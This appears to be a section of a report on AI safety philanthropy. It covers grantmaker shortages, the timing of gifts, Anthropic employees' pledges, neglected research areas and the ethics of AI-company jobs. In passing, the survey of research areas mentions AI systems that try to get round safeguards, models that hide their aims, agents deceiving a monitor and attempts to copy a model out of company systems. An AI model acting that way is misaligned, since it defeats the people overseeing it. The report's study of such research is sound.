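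Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, who wrote the post, replied that his foundation already supports many of the same groups. He said some want money from other donors to avoid depending on one funder. Others have only recently become able to use more funding, and his staff can't check on them every few months. Some are waiting in the foundation's queue. He expected most of his team's new staff time to go to strategy and active grantmaking, which a temporary assessor would find much harder.

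The two positions are compatible. The shortage of people to allocate money is easier to relieve for established organisations than for projects that don't exist yet, because a quick assessment may be good enough when an organisation has a record that outsiders can check.

Grantmakers can easily overestimate their own contribution. If another grantmaker would have approved the same projects a year later, someone who directs $30 million has only funded that work a year sooner. Suppose a dollar spent next year does 80% as much good as a dollar spent now. Bringing the $30 million forward by a year is then worth $6 million of this year's grants, plus whatever her judgement adds. If next year's dollar does only a third as much good, the earlier funding is worth $20 million. The benefit could be larger if the money would otherwise have waited much longer.

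### Why grantmakers are hard to hire

Hazell thinks the scarcest people are relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of experience, and can set a strategy, build a team and manage others. Coefficient Giving has less trouble attracting bright applicants at the start of their careers. Muehlhauser partly disagreed about the experience required. He named four colleagues who joined his team straight from university or around the time of graduate school and directed large sums within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser agreed that the foundation can take on only so many junior people before it needs more managers, a limit research organisations also face.

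A good grantmaker has to know a little about many areas, judge whether a particular team can carry out its plan, and persuade a busy chief executive to approve the money. People who can do all this usually have other valuable work, much of which would be lost if they moved into grantmaking. Experienced people from outside the field may not share its aims. One grantmaker in AI governance said that, for this reason, it is usually better to hire someone young and committed and give them time to learn.

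The job also has drawbacks that put off people who would be good at it. Most of a grantmaker's work is invisible, whereas researchers publish papers that their peers can admire. Grantmakers seldom have six months to study one question, and they must regularly refuse people who care deeply about their projects. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, which is unusual in a field where some jobs attract hundreds of applicants.

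Better advice could also affect how quickly donors give. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that offer an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for giving the money to charities. Americans held more than $326 billion in these accounts in the 2024 fiscal year, and over a third of the accounts make no grants in a typical year. Hazell argues that funders will commit more if skilled people can find and check projects for them. If so, *M* in the formula depends partly on *G*.

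### Giving before the money arrives

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman made a case for giving early that depends on how fast returns diminish. He usually gives half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors that year and $10 million the next. An extra $100,000 would increase its budget by 10% in the first year but by only 1% in the second.

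The same point holds for a smaller increase. Suppose a charity will receive $1 million this year and $3 million next year. A gift of $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 10% or next year's by 3.3%. If returns are logarithmic, the gift does 2.9 times as much good this year as it would next year. If progress grows with the square root of the budget, the gift does 1.7 times as much. If returns don't diminish, the timing makes no difference.

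Funding might not triple, however. The table shows what a small gift next year would be worth compared with the same gift now.

| Other funding next year | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| Triples | 33% | 58% |
| Stays the same | 100% | 100% |
| Halves | 200% | 141% |

If funding will either triple or halve by next year and returns are logarithmic, giving now is better when the chance of tripling is above 60%. At exactly 60%, a dollar next year is worth an average of 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 200%, or 100%, of a dollar now. A donor who thinks halving is fairly likely should therefore keep some money back, even if she expects funding to grow on average.

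Large funders can also weaken the case for giving early by acting on the same forecast. If they shift spending from later years to now until a dollar does as much good now as later, small donors gain nothing by hurrying. There are signs of this in global health. Pollard reports that in July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work in the future. In AI safety, however, Coefficient Giving says it lacks the staff to spend as fast as it would like, so a small donor who already knows of a good project may still have an advantage.

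Kaufman thought early money was especially useful if it helped an organisation prepare for growth. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, prepared by securing investment in its supply of mobile phones, which recipients need to get the money. An AI safety organisation might hire a head of operations or train research managers so it can take on more people when larger grants arrive.

The increase in funding that Kaufman expected may already have begun for the field as a whole. Philanthropic funding is due to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, though most of that comes from existing funders rather than Anthropic's staff. A donor deciding in December 2026 has only a few months before many employees can sell or give away most of their shares. The argument for giving soon is now strongest for organisations that the current increase has missed but that employees' donations are likely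 to reach.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has lost a large new funder before. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund began making big grants with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed that November. One person who remembers the period thinks the fund roughly doubled the money available for AI safety. Many people left jobs where they were earning to give and started organisations. Then funding fell back to about its old level, but more people were competing for it, so applicants had to meet a much higher standard. He guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had given up a lot to change careers and would not have done so without FTX's money, though nobody seems to have counted them.

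Suppose a field spends $10 million a year on 100 people. A new donor doubles the money, and the workforce grows to 150. If the donor then leaves, the field can pay only 100 people at the old rate, so either 50 people must leave or average pay must fall below that rate. Some of the original 100 may lose their funding.

Anthropic's money differs from FTX's partly because the company has a real business, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Sataua. When FTX failed, charities faced demands to return money they had already received. Kaufman told Transformer that this wouldn't happen with donations of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

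A fall in the share price is a more ordinary danger. The Public Benefit Fund's shares, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts were together worth about $184 billion at the opening price on November 19 and $144 billion by the close on November 23. The founders could also change their minds, and employees may give more slowly than they now intend.

Donors and workers face different risks if the money doesn't arrive. Someone who gave $10,000 early has still paid for $10,000 of work, though she may wish she had saved it for the shortage. Someone who left a career for a one-year grant may be unable to return to her old job, and she will be looking for another grant at the same time as everyone else. An organisation that hires on the strength of pledges passes this risk on to its staff. Money in the bank is a much safer basis for a job offer than a founder's promise or an estimate of what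 employees might give.

### Whether the money would favour technical research

Some critics expect donors from AI companies to support technical research and avoid campaigns that would restrict their employers. This could happen even if the donors are sincere, because people who join Anthropic tend to believe that a company can build advanced AI while making it safer, and they may choose charities that share this belief. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

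The strongest evidence on the other side is that Anthropic and its staff already pay for political work, so not all of the money goes to technical research. By March 2026, employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, two of whom were known for promoting AI safety laws. Anthropic said it gave to Public First Action to draw attention to an urgent policy debate. But it also used that announcement to support tighter controls on chip exports, which could hold back its Chinese competitors, so the gift is weak evidence that donors would pay for policies that hurt the company.

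Conflicts of interest can also arise within technical work. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has noted that its employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, while METR refuses it. Such funding may make outsiders trust a reviewer's findings less, even if it doesn't affect the reviewer's judgement. But Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who criticises effective altruism, would welcome Anthropic employees donating to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than most donors do.

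Legal rules could limit how much of the money goes to lobbying, even if donors want to fund it. Anthropic says none of the Public Benefit Fund's stock will pay for lobbying or political giving. Employees have pledged many of their shares to 501(c)(3) organisations, US charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts but can do only limited lobbying. These gifts can easily go to a research institute but not to a group that mainly lobbies. An employee who wants to support lobbying may have to use other money and lose the company's match.

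The choice of adviser also matters, because if Anthropic's employees rely on the same few advisers, the field will gain many donors but few new independent opinions about what to fund. One critic of the large AI safety funders argues that their grantmaking teams have a research culture and friendly relations with researchers, which may lead them to favor research proposals over advocacy. Coefficient Giving has itself asked for other funders to correct its blind spots. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, though their spokesperson said they had moved the stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally.

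## Which kinds of AI safety work have stayed neglected

Newcomers and donors who want to avoid crowded work can get opposite answers about whether an area is neglected, depending on whether they count papers or grants. AI control is the study of how to use an AI system safely even if the system tries to get round its safeguards. It accounts for only nine of the 2,328 safety papers that the three big machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. Yet grantmakers at Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab that pioneered AI control.

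### What the conference papers cover

The team that collected the papers had a language model assign each one to a single subject.

| Subject | What researchers work on | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside models | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
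| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether models could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for dangerous behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact with each other | 45 |
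| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of idealised agents | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules for AI companies and governments | 26 |
| Control | Safe use of models that may resist safeguards | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | How AI might develop and what to do about it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models with a deliberately trained flaw, for study | 5 |
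| Biological risk | Misuse of AI to make biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems' own interests matter | 2 |

Interpretability, alignment training and adversarial robustness make up 61% of the papers. The eleven smallest subjects together make up 11%.

A low count is weak evidence of neglect when researchers publish elsewhere. These conferences mostly accept technical methods and experiments, whereas policy specialists write reports and brief officials. This is why policy has only 26 papers, even though McAleese counted about 500 people in policy, advocacy and similar work. Biological risk has three papers, but Coefficient Giving has made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants so far in 2026, up from $30 million in 2024. Much of this funding probably has little to do with AI. Forecasters and agent foundations researchers often publish blog posts, and a company that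 monitors its own models may publish nothing.

The count of 45 papers on multi-agent safety is better evidence of neglect, because the subject is technical and suits machine-learning conferences. But the count may be too low, because each paper gets only one label. A test of whether a group of AI agents can deceive a monitor, for example, might be labeled as monitoring or deception instead. Funding may also grow. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that plans to give $100 million in 2026, has made cooperation between AI systems one of its three AI safety priorities.

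Counting grants by subject can also be misleading. One list of grants with published amounts includes only about $1 million for interpretability, the subject with the most papers. AI companies pay for a lot of interpretability research themselves, and a general grant to a lab or fellowship doesn't show which subjects it supports.

Important projects can also be missing from a subject with a fair number of papers. There are 53 papers on monitoring, but Coefficient Giving says that funders lack promising applications to build tools that detect dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use. It says the same about better systems for reporting AI incidents.

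### Areas that are no longer neglected

Interpretability was once a small speciality, but in 2023 it overtook adversarial robustness, which had been the largest subject at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. Dangerous-capability evaluations, deception and monitoring had almost no papers in the early years and now have a combined 142.

Some safety research has become ordinary commercial practice, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A search for preprints about this method finds 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Companies use it to make their products more helpful, so most of this work would probably continue even if every safety donor stopped funding it.

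More recently, technical nonprofits were short of money. In January 2025, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the main funder was probably giving too little to groups such as FAR.AI, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on its view that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable. It has since spent heavily to catch up. FAR.AI raised over $30 million from several funders in 2025, and MATS received nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving. In 2026 the foundation approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

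### What the main funder leaves out

Most of the money that Coefficient Giving allocates comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and often 80% of the funding of the organisations it supports. Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic funding was about 73% in 2025. Forecasts for 2026, which are partly guesses, put it at 56%. Funding is similarly concentrated in the conference papers, where Open Philanthropy appears in 120 and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10.

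When one donor is this large, its choices can decide which areas have money. Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- work on digital sentience and on how to regulate explosive growth
- the rationality community, including the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- outreach to high-school students

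He added that it gave little or nothing to political campaigns, nuclear security, many think tanks outside the US, or organisations that fell below its standard, such as most of those working on agent foundations.

Some of these exclusions are weak evidence about the value of the work. American foundations can't contribute to political campaigns, and many foreign think tanks don't want to seem influenced by an American organisation. Good Ventures said it withdrew because it wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies, which its leaders believed in more and had time to oversee. Agent foundations is different, because the foundation's grantmakers thought most of the work wasn't good enough.

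Parts of the list are now out of date. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds again. It also agreed to consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups and some work on long-term strategy. The earlier restriction on conservative groups was narrower than some people believed. Luke Muehlhauser wrote that its boundaries were fuzzy and rejected the claim that Good Ventures avoided anything "even slightly right of center". In 2026, Moskovitz also helped fund Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme started by Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the rationality community.

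Todd also identified small projects as a gap. A large foundation can easily overlook new organisations that need less than $250,000, or people who need an answer quickly. This has improved a little. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, though its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, has won a Fields Medal. Manifund and BlueDot Impact, which specialise in fast grants, expect to give about $10 million between them in 2026, about 0.5% of the philanthropic total. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, is in a transitional period and may pay late.

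### How much further outside money goes

Todd guessed that organisations in the excluded categories could reach only about 25% of the field's philanthropic money. He had recently helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and estimated that proposals from these organisations had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good per dollar as others in that round to get funded.

That is a plausible size for the effect. If exclusion cuts an area's funding to a quarter of what it would have been, the next dollar there is worth four times as much with logarithmic returns and twice as much with square-root returns. But Todd was describing one grant round almost two years ago, and he expected new donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

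In October 2025, Coefficient Giving gave a higher estimate. It said it could typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. It gave four reasons and no calculation:

- **Scope.** Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups.
- **Independence.** Some organisations work better with a mixture of donors. A group that works on European policy, for example, benefits from having identifiably European funders.
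- **Blind spots.** Other donors can make bets that Coefficient Giving has wrongly passed over.
- **Size.** The whole field has too little money. Philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risk.

The last reason doesn't support the estimate. If the whole field is short of money, Good Ventures' own marginal grants are also more valuable, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

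The point about independence can support a large ratio, because many organisations want only a minority of their money to come from one source. If an organisation won't accept more than half its budget from Good Ventures, each dollar from someone else lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Suppose a dollar does *v* units of good there, and Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit elsewhere. The outside donor's dollar does *v* units and also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*:

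good done by the outside dollar = *v* + (*v* − 1) = 2*v* − 1

If the organisation is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the matching adds nothing. If it is twice as good, the outside dollar does 3 units of good. Coefficient Giving's range of 2 to 5 corresponds to a *v* between 1.5 and 3. These match Todd's figures, but there is no sign that Coefficient Giving worked out its estimate this way.

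Coefficient Giving published the estimate in an appeal to new donors, so it had a reason to be optimistic. Its grantmakers also know the field far better than most people who might check the estimate. The figure applies to opportunities they picked for donors who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone choosing an organisation at random from an excluded category should expect much less. The advantage should also shrink as Anthropic's employees and other new donors fund the best of these opportunities.

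### Whether political advocacy is the most neglected area

Many critics of AI safety funders think political advocacy is the field's biggest gap. In April 2026, one of them pointed out that the AI industry had spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000. A 501(c)(4) is an American nonprofit that can lobby freely, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. The writer urged donors to move their money from research charities to AI safety 501(c)(4)s.

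The ratio of more than 300 to 1 exaggerates the gap because it compares a whole industry's lobbying with the $310,000 spent by one organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had a larger team and had received $3 million from Coefficient Giving in August 2024. Also, the more than 500 organisations that lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025 didn't all oppose safety rules.

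A rough estimate from 2025 put total spending on direct advocacy for AI safety at $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the field's money, with a 90% confidence range of 1% to 15% for that share. If $20 million is right, the industry spent about five times as much, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 300 to 1.

The writer also found only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, by searching for the word "policy". A reader then named five more that the search had missed, each over $1 million. All five went to ordinary charities, so they aren't evidence that 501(c)(4)s were well funded.

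#### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025, is the clearest case of an advocacy group that couldn't raise enough money. It wanted Congress to require licences for the most advanced AI systems. In two years its staff met with congressional staffers 406 times, and three congressional offices accepted its edits to draft bills.

A former employee blamed the closure partly on funders setting too high a standard for advocacy. Funders worry that bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lead to a flawed law that is hard to repeal, whereas unsuccessful research usually just wastes money. He also thought funders favour research because they employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

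But while he was writing his account, several people who knew the funders told him that the center's own mistakes had mattered more. It had hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable roles, and two founding members had left early. He then gave these problems more weight. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center more than once, and he knew of no funder that had turned it down without at least a brief look. The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders reject advocacy in general. It still left a gap, because he knew of no other advocacy group drafting such ambitious legislation.

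#### Research against advocacy

One reader objected that the important distinction is between research and advocacy, not between two kinds of nonprofit. MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US are advocacy groups that can receive tax-deductible donations, and the reader thought nearly all such groups were short of money too. If so, the shortage has more to do with funders' views on advocacy than with tax law.

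The writer accepted that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than legal status, but argued that legal status still affects who can give. Most private foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't easily support a 501(c)(4), so its individual donors are harder to replace.

Individuals who give to a 501(c)(4) lose the charitable tax deduction. Suppose someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a charity. Under the 2026 rules, the first $25,000 isn't deductible, and the rest reduces her federal tax by 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs her $658,750. For the same cost, she could give only $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), so each dollar there must do about 1.5 times as much good to make up for the lost deduction. Gifts of shares need a separate calculation because of capital gains tax.

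#### Political spending in 2026

The comparison with $310,000 used figures for 2025, and political spending on AI safety has grown greatly since then. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave its $40 million in two equal gifts, in February and July, on condition that Public First Action not use the money to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). Citation Needed, which tracks political spending, describes Anthropic as the chief funder of Public First Action's network. But if the $80 million included only the first gift, other donors had already given about $60 million.

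Some of those donors are anonymous. Public First Action passes money to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million of that money came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic.

Industry groups were no longer outspending supporters of AI safeguards in elections. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the supporters' super PACs had spent nearly $28 million, while pro-industry groups had spent $22 million. The main industry network, Leading the Future, had the larger reserves. Citation Needed puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million and its spending at $37.6 million.

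A large share of the money went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks, or 42% of their primary spending.

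One defeat can't show whether this kind of spending works, since the campaign may have influenced other politicians, including Lasher. But the defeat should lower confidence in an adviser's estimate that gifts to politicians and political committees do about five times as much good as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s. The adviser didn't publish a calculation, and another $1 million would have added little to a race in which Public First had already spent $15 million.

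More groups are entering. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Public First Action announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, and that two Democratic operatives founded another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose Leading the Future.

Small donors may still be hard to replace in giving directly to political candidates and ordinary political committees. The law limits how much each person can give them, so a billionaire can't simply make up for a hundred missing donors. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation said that even a well-funded organisation depends on small donors for this reason.

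Political advocacy as a whole is therefore no longer the field's most neglected area, if it ever was. There is a stronger case that groups lobbying for strict limits on AI development are neglected. In late 2025, one donor who reviewed the field found only one 501(c)(4), ControlAI, that advocated a pause. ControlAI had briefed more than 250 lawmakers in four countries by April 2026, but it was accepting only gifts of at least $100,000, so most people who agreed with it couldn't donate.

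### Security, digital minds, other countries and theory

**AI security.** The conferences accepted 584 papers on adversarial robustness and red-teaming, but these mainly concern how a model behaves under attack, rather than how to stop someone from stealing it. Coefficient Giving also lists missing security tools, such as software to detect and block attempts to copy a model out of a company's systems. Security specialists are in demand, but few AI safety programmes train them. However, AI companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, and they keep much of their security work secret, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap is.

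Researchers who study digital minds ask whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. The field has only two conference papers, but philosophers and cognitive scientists would usually publish elsewhere. The main funder's absence until October 2025 is better evidence of neglect. Longview now has a fund for digital minds, and AI welfare is one of Macroscopic's priorities. The field is probably still very small, though it could grow fast.

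**Work outside the US and UK.** Todd thought there were probably more than 20 think tanks outside the US that could take only limited funding from Good Ventures because they were concerned about American influence. Coefficient Giving says many important countries lack people to develop and promote AI policy. A French donor to a French institute may be much harder to replace than an American who gives the same amount, and only Chinese citizens can support some projects in China. But counts of the field can exaggerate how neglected this work is in other countries. McAleese's count, for example, missed many Chinese institutes.

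**Theoretical research.** Agent foundations has 27 conference papers. MIRI, which did much to create the area, moved from research to communications and policy in 2024, and most projects have not met the main funder's standard. But theory in general is attracting more money, including the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute. Mathematicians who want to work on AI safety may therefore find support more easily than before, unless they want to study agent foundations.

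The confidence ratings below are judgements about whether each area is still neglected in December 2026, not about how much good another person or dollar would do there.

| Area | Evidence of neglect | Likely reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 27 papers; MIRI left research; little support from the main funder | Grantmakers doubt its value, and few of them know the area well | High |
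| Digital minds | Two papers; the main funder stayed out until October 2025 | Donor's priorities; an unfamiliar subject | Fairly high |
| Lobbying for strict limits on AI | Center for AI Policy closed; very few groups advocate a pause | Legal limits on foundations; fear of a political backlash | Medium |
| Policy work outside the US and UK | Think tanks lack local donors; few applications from some countries | Wariness of American money; few local founders | Medium |
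| AI security | Missing tools; few training programmes | Scarce specialists; secrecy may hide existing work | Medium |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Main funder stopped supporting many groups | Donor's priorities, which have since widened | Fairly low |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 papers in a subject that suits the conferences | Unclear; other labels may hide some of the work | Fairly low |
| Election spending | Little before 2026; the safety side then outspent the industry up to June | Foundations can't contribute to campaigns | Low |
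| AI control | Nine papers, but large grants | Researchers publish much of it elsewhere | Very low |

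## Jobs at AI companies and the claim that someone else would take them

AI companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety, but far more of their employees build or sell increasingly capable AI systems. Someone who fears these systems could cause a catastrophe might still help build them, reasoning that the company would otherwise hire someone else. The same argument can make a company's safety jobs look less worthwhile. Philosophers discussed this argument long before these companies existed, often using weapons research as the example.

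### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist who has poor health and small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster.

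Utilitarians judge an act by the total good and harm that result, so they would tell George to accept the job. On their view, he is responsible for the rival's extra weapons research if he could have prevented it. Williams calls this "negative responsibility". He objects that it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. He also thinks people lose their integrity if they treat their own moral feelings as just another harm to weigh.

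Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, defends judging acts by their consequences. But he thinks a scientist who justifies weapons work by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will" has often overlooked some consequences. If the scientist declines the job, he can look for more useful research, which the rival candidate might never have done. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues. A rival who failed to get the job would have no such effect, because he would only complain about the lack of openings. And if the scientist takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he must deceive his employer for years, which may make him dishonest elsewhere or leave him disgusted with himself.

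Williams distrusts appeals to side effects, because people accept very doubtful ones when they support the respectable answer. Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. The consequences might favour taking the job for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, and Glover thinks it self-indulgent to keep one's hands clean at other people's expense.

Glover also discusses harms that seem too small to count. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every plate and claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager would notice one missing bean. The villagers are just as hungry, so Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't excuse her part in a harmful project by pointing out how many others work on it.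 She would have to argue separately that the others would do as much harm without her.

### MacAskill's petrochemical engineer

In his 2013 paper on earning to give, MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who could earn more at a petrochemical company than in a harmless job and donate the difference. If she turned the job down, someone else would take it, so he expects emissions to be no higher with her in it. They might be lower, since she cares about the harm they do. Her donations would help people, and nobody would be worse off.

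In some jobs, who gets hurt depends on who is hired. A trader who speculates on wheat makes different trades than her replacement would, and so harms different people. MacAskill thinks her job can still be acceptable if the harm is an unintended side effect and she either does less harm than her replacement would or does far more good with her donations. He compares such cases to that of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories inefficiently for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

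MacAskill is willing to grant that integrity gives George a strong reason to refuse. But he points out that many people have no deep commitment against the job they are considering, or have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate oil companies because she wants lower emissions, without realising that she could reduce emissions more by working for one and donating her salary. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to support Karl Marx.

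In a 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd replies that even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still large. He adds that most moral theories other than consequentialism forbid harming someone even if they will be harmed regardless, so it would be wrong to shoot a person just before a hitman does.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* objects that the argument from replaceability could excuse any job, including drug dealing. MacAskill rules out such careers, partly because morally sensitive people would find it very hard to pursue them. The article answers that people who commit terrible crimes often think of themselves as good. In a comment, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that replaceability can excuse indirect harms but not acts wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights. The article's author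 replied with the case of ten hitmen who each give the victim a dose of poison too weak to kill on its own.

MacAskill's conditions are harder to meet at an AI company than at an oil company. An engineer who is slightly better than her replacement hardly changes emissions, but an outstanding AI researcher might bring a dangerous system noticeably closer. The possible harm is also far greater. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future in double digits. Suppose the risk is 10%, and that hiring an engineer instead of the runner-up raises it by a millionth of its size. With eight billion people alive, that is 800 expected deaths. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, she would have to donate $4 million to save as many people. The millionth is an invented figure,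 but even a very small increase in risk could cancel out a generous donor's gifts.

### Work that makes AI more capable

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), 80,000 Hours says that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It counts sales, fundraising and operations among these jobs, as well as research on larger models. It argues that taking one can do harm even though many other people apply. A job offer is some evidence that you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talent, so another able worker would add to the work that gets done.

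A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. A company that pays this much presumably expects an extra engineer to be worth even more. But high pay also attracts good runners-up, so the pay is better evidence that the company benefits from growing than that any one person would be hard to replace.

The effect of declining also depends on where the runner-up would otherwise work. Suppose an engineer would speed up AI development by 10 units a year. If she declines, there is an 80% chance that the company hires a runner-up who would add 9. Declining then prevents 2.8 units (10 − 0.8 × 9). But suppose the runner-up, if rejected, would join a rival AI company and add 6 units. If the engineer accepts, the two of them add 16 units. If she declines, the runner-up adds an expected 8.4 (an 80% chance of 9 and a 20% chance of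 6), so declining prevents 7.6. The excuse that someone else would do the work is therefore much weaker when that person would work in the industry anyway.

One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous advisers defended taking such jobs to gain skills for later safety work. About 6,000 authors attended the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by only 1/6,000. The adviser thought the later benefit to safety was likely to be much larger. There were about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022, so someone who moved to safety would enlarge that field by 1/300, a share 20 times as large. Taking the job would still do more harm than good if a 1% increase in capabilities work does more than 20 times as much harm as a 1% increase in safety work does good. The researcher might also never switch. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use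 it to justify unethical acts, and advises looking for the same skills elsewhere.

In George's case, the replacement would have done more harm because he was keener. An AI engineer's concern about safety makes a similar difference only if the job gives her some discretion. Someone who helps decide whether a model is ready for release can act on her worries, but someone who makes training code run faster will probably write much the same code as an unworried colleague. She could still object to the company's decisions or resign. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees' complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. But her colleagues may change her views instead, and 80,000 Hours' career review says that the hope of influencing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

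Speeding up AI might also reduce some risks. If computing power keeps growing while other progress slows, developers could later use the accumulated hardware to make sudden advances, leaving less time to study each new system. If one company is unusually careful, helping it stay ahead of reckless rivals could also be worthwhile. 80,000 Hours takes both possibilities seriously but still recommends, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work that mainly speeds up AI.

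### Safety work inside a company

The advice is much more favourable for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, such as alignment research, protecting models from theft and writing rules for their release. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these are among the best jobs available to people who suit them. These jobs are often hard to fill, and staff may get better models and more computing power than outsiders. But according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some company employees report having little more access than academics.

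A company is likely to pay for safety work anyway if it improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback does. It has less reason to fund research that might delay a release. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Several senior members of the team left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work. That is weaker evidence of falling commitment, because a company can drop one line of safety research in favour of a better one.

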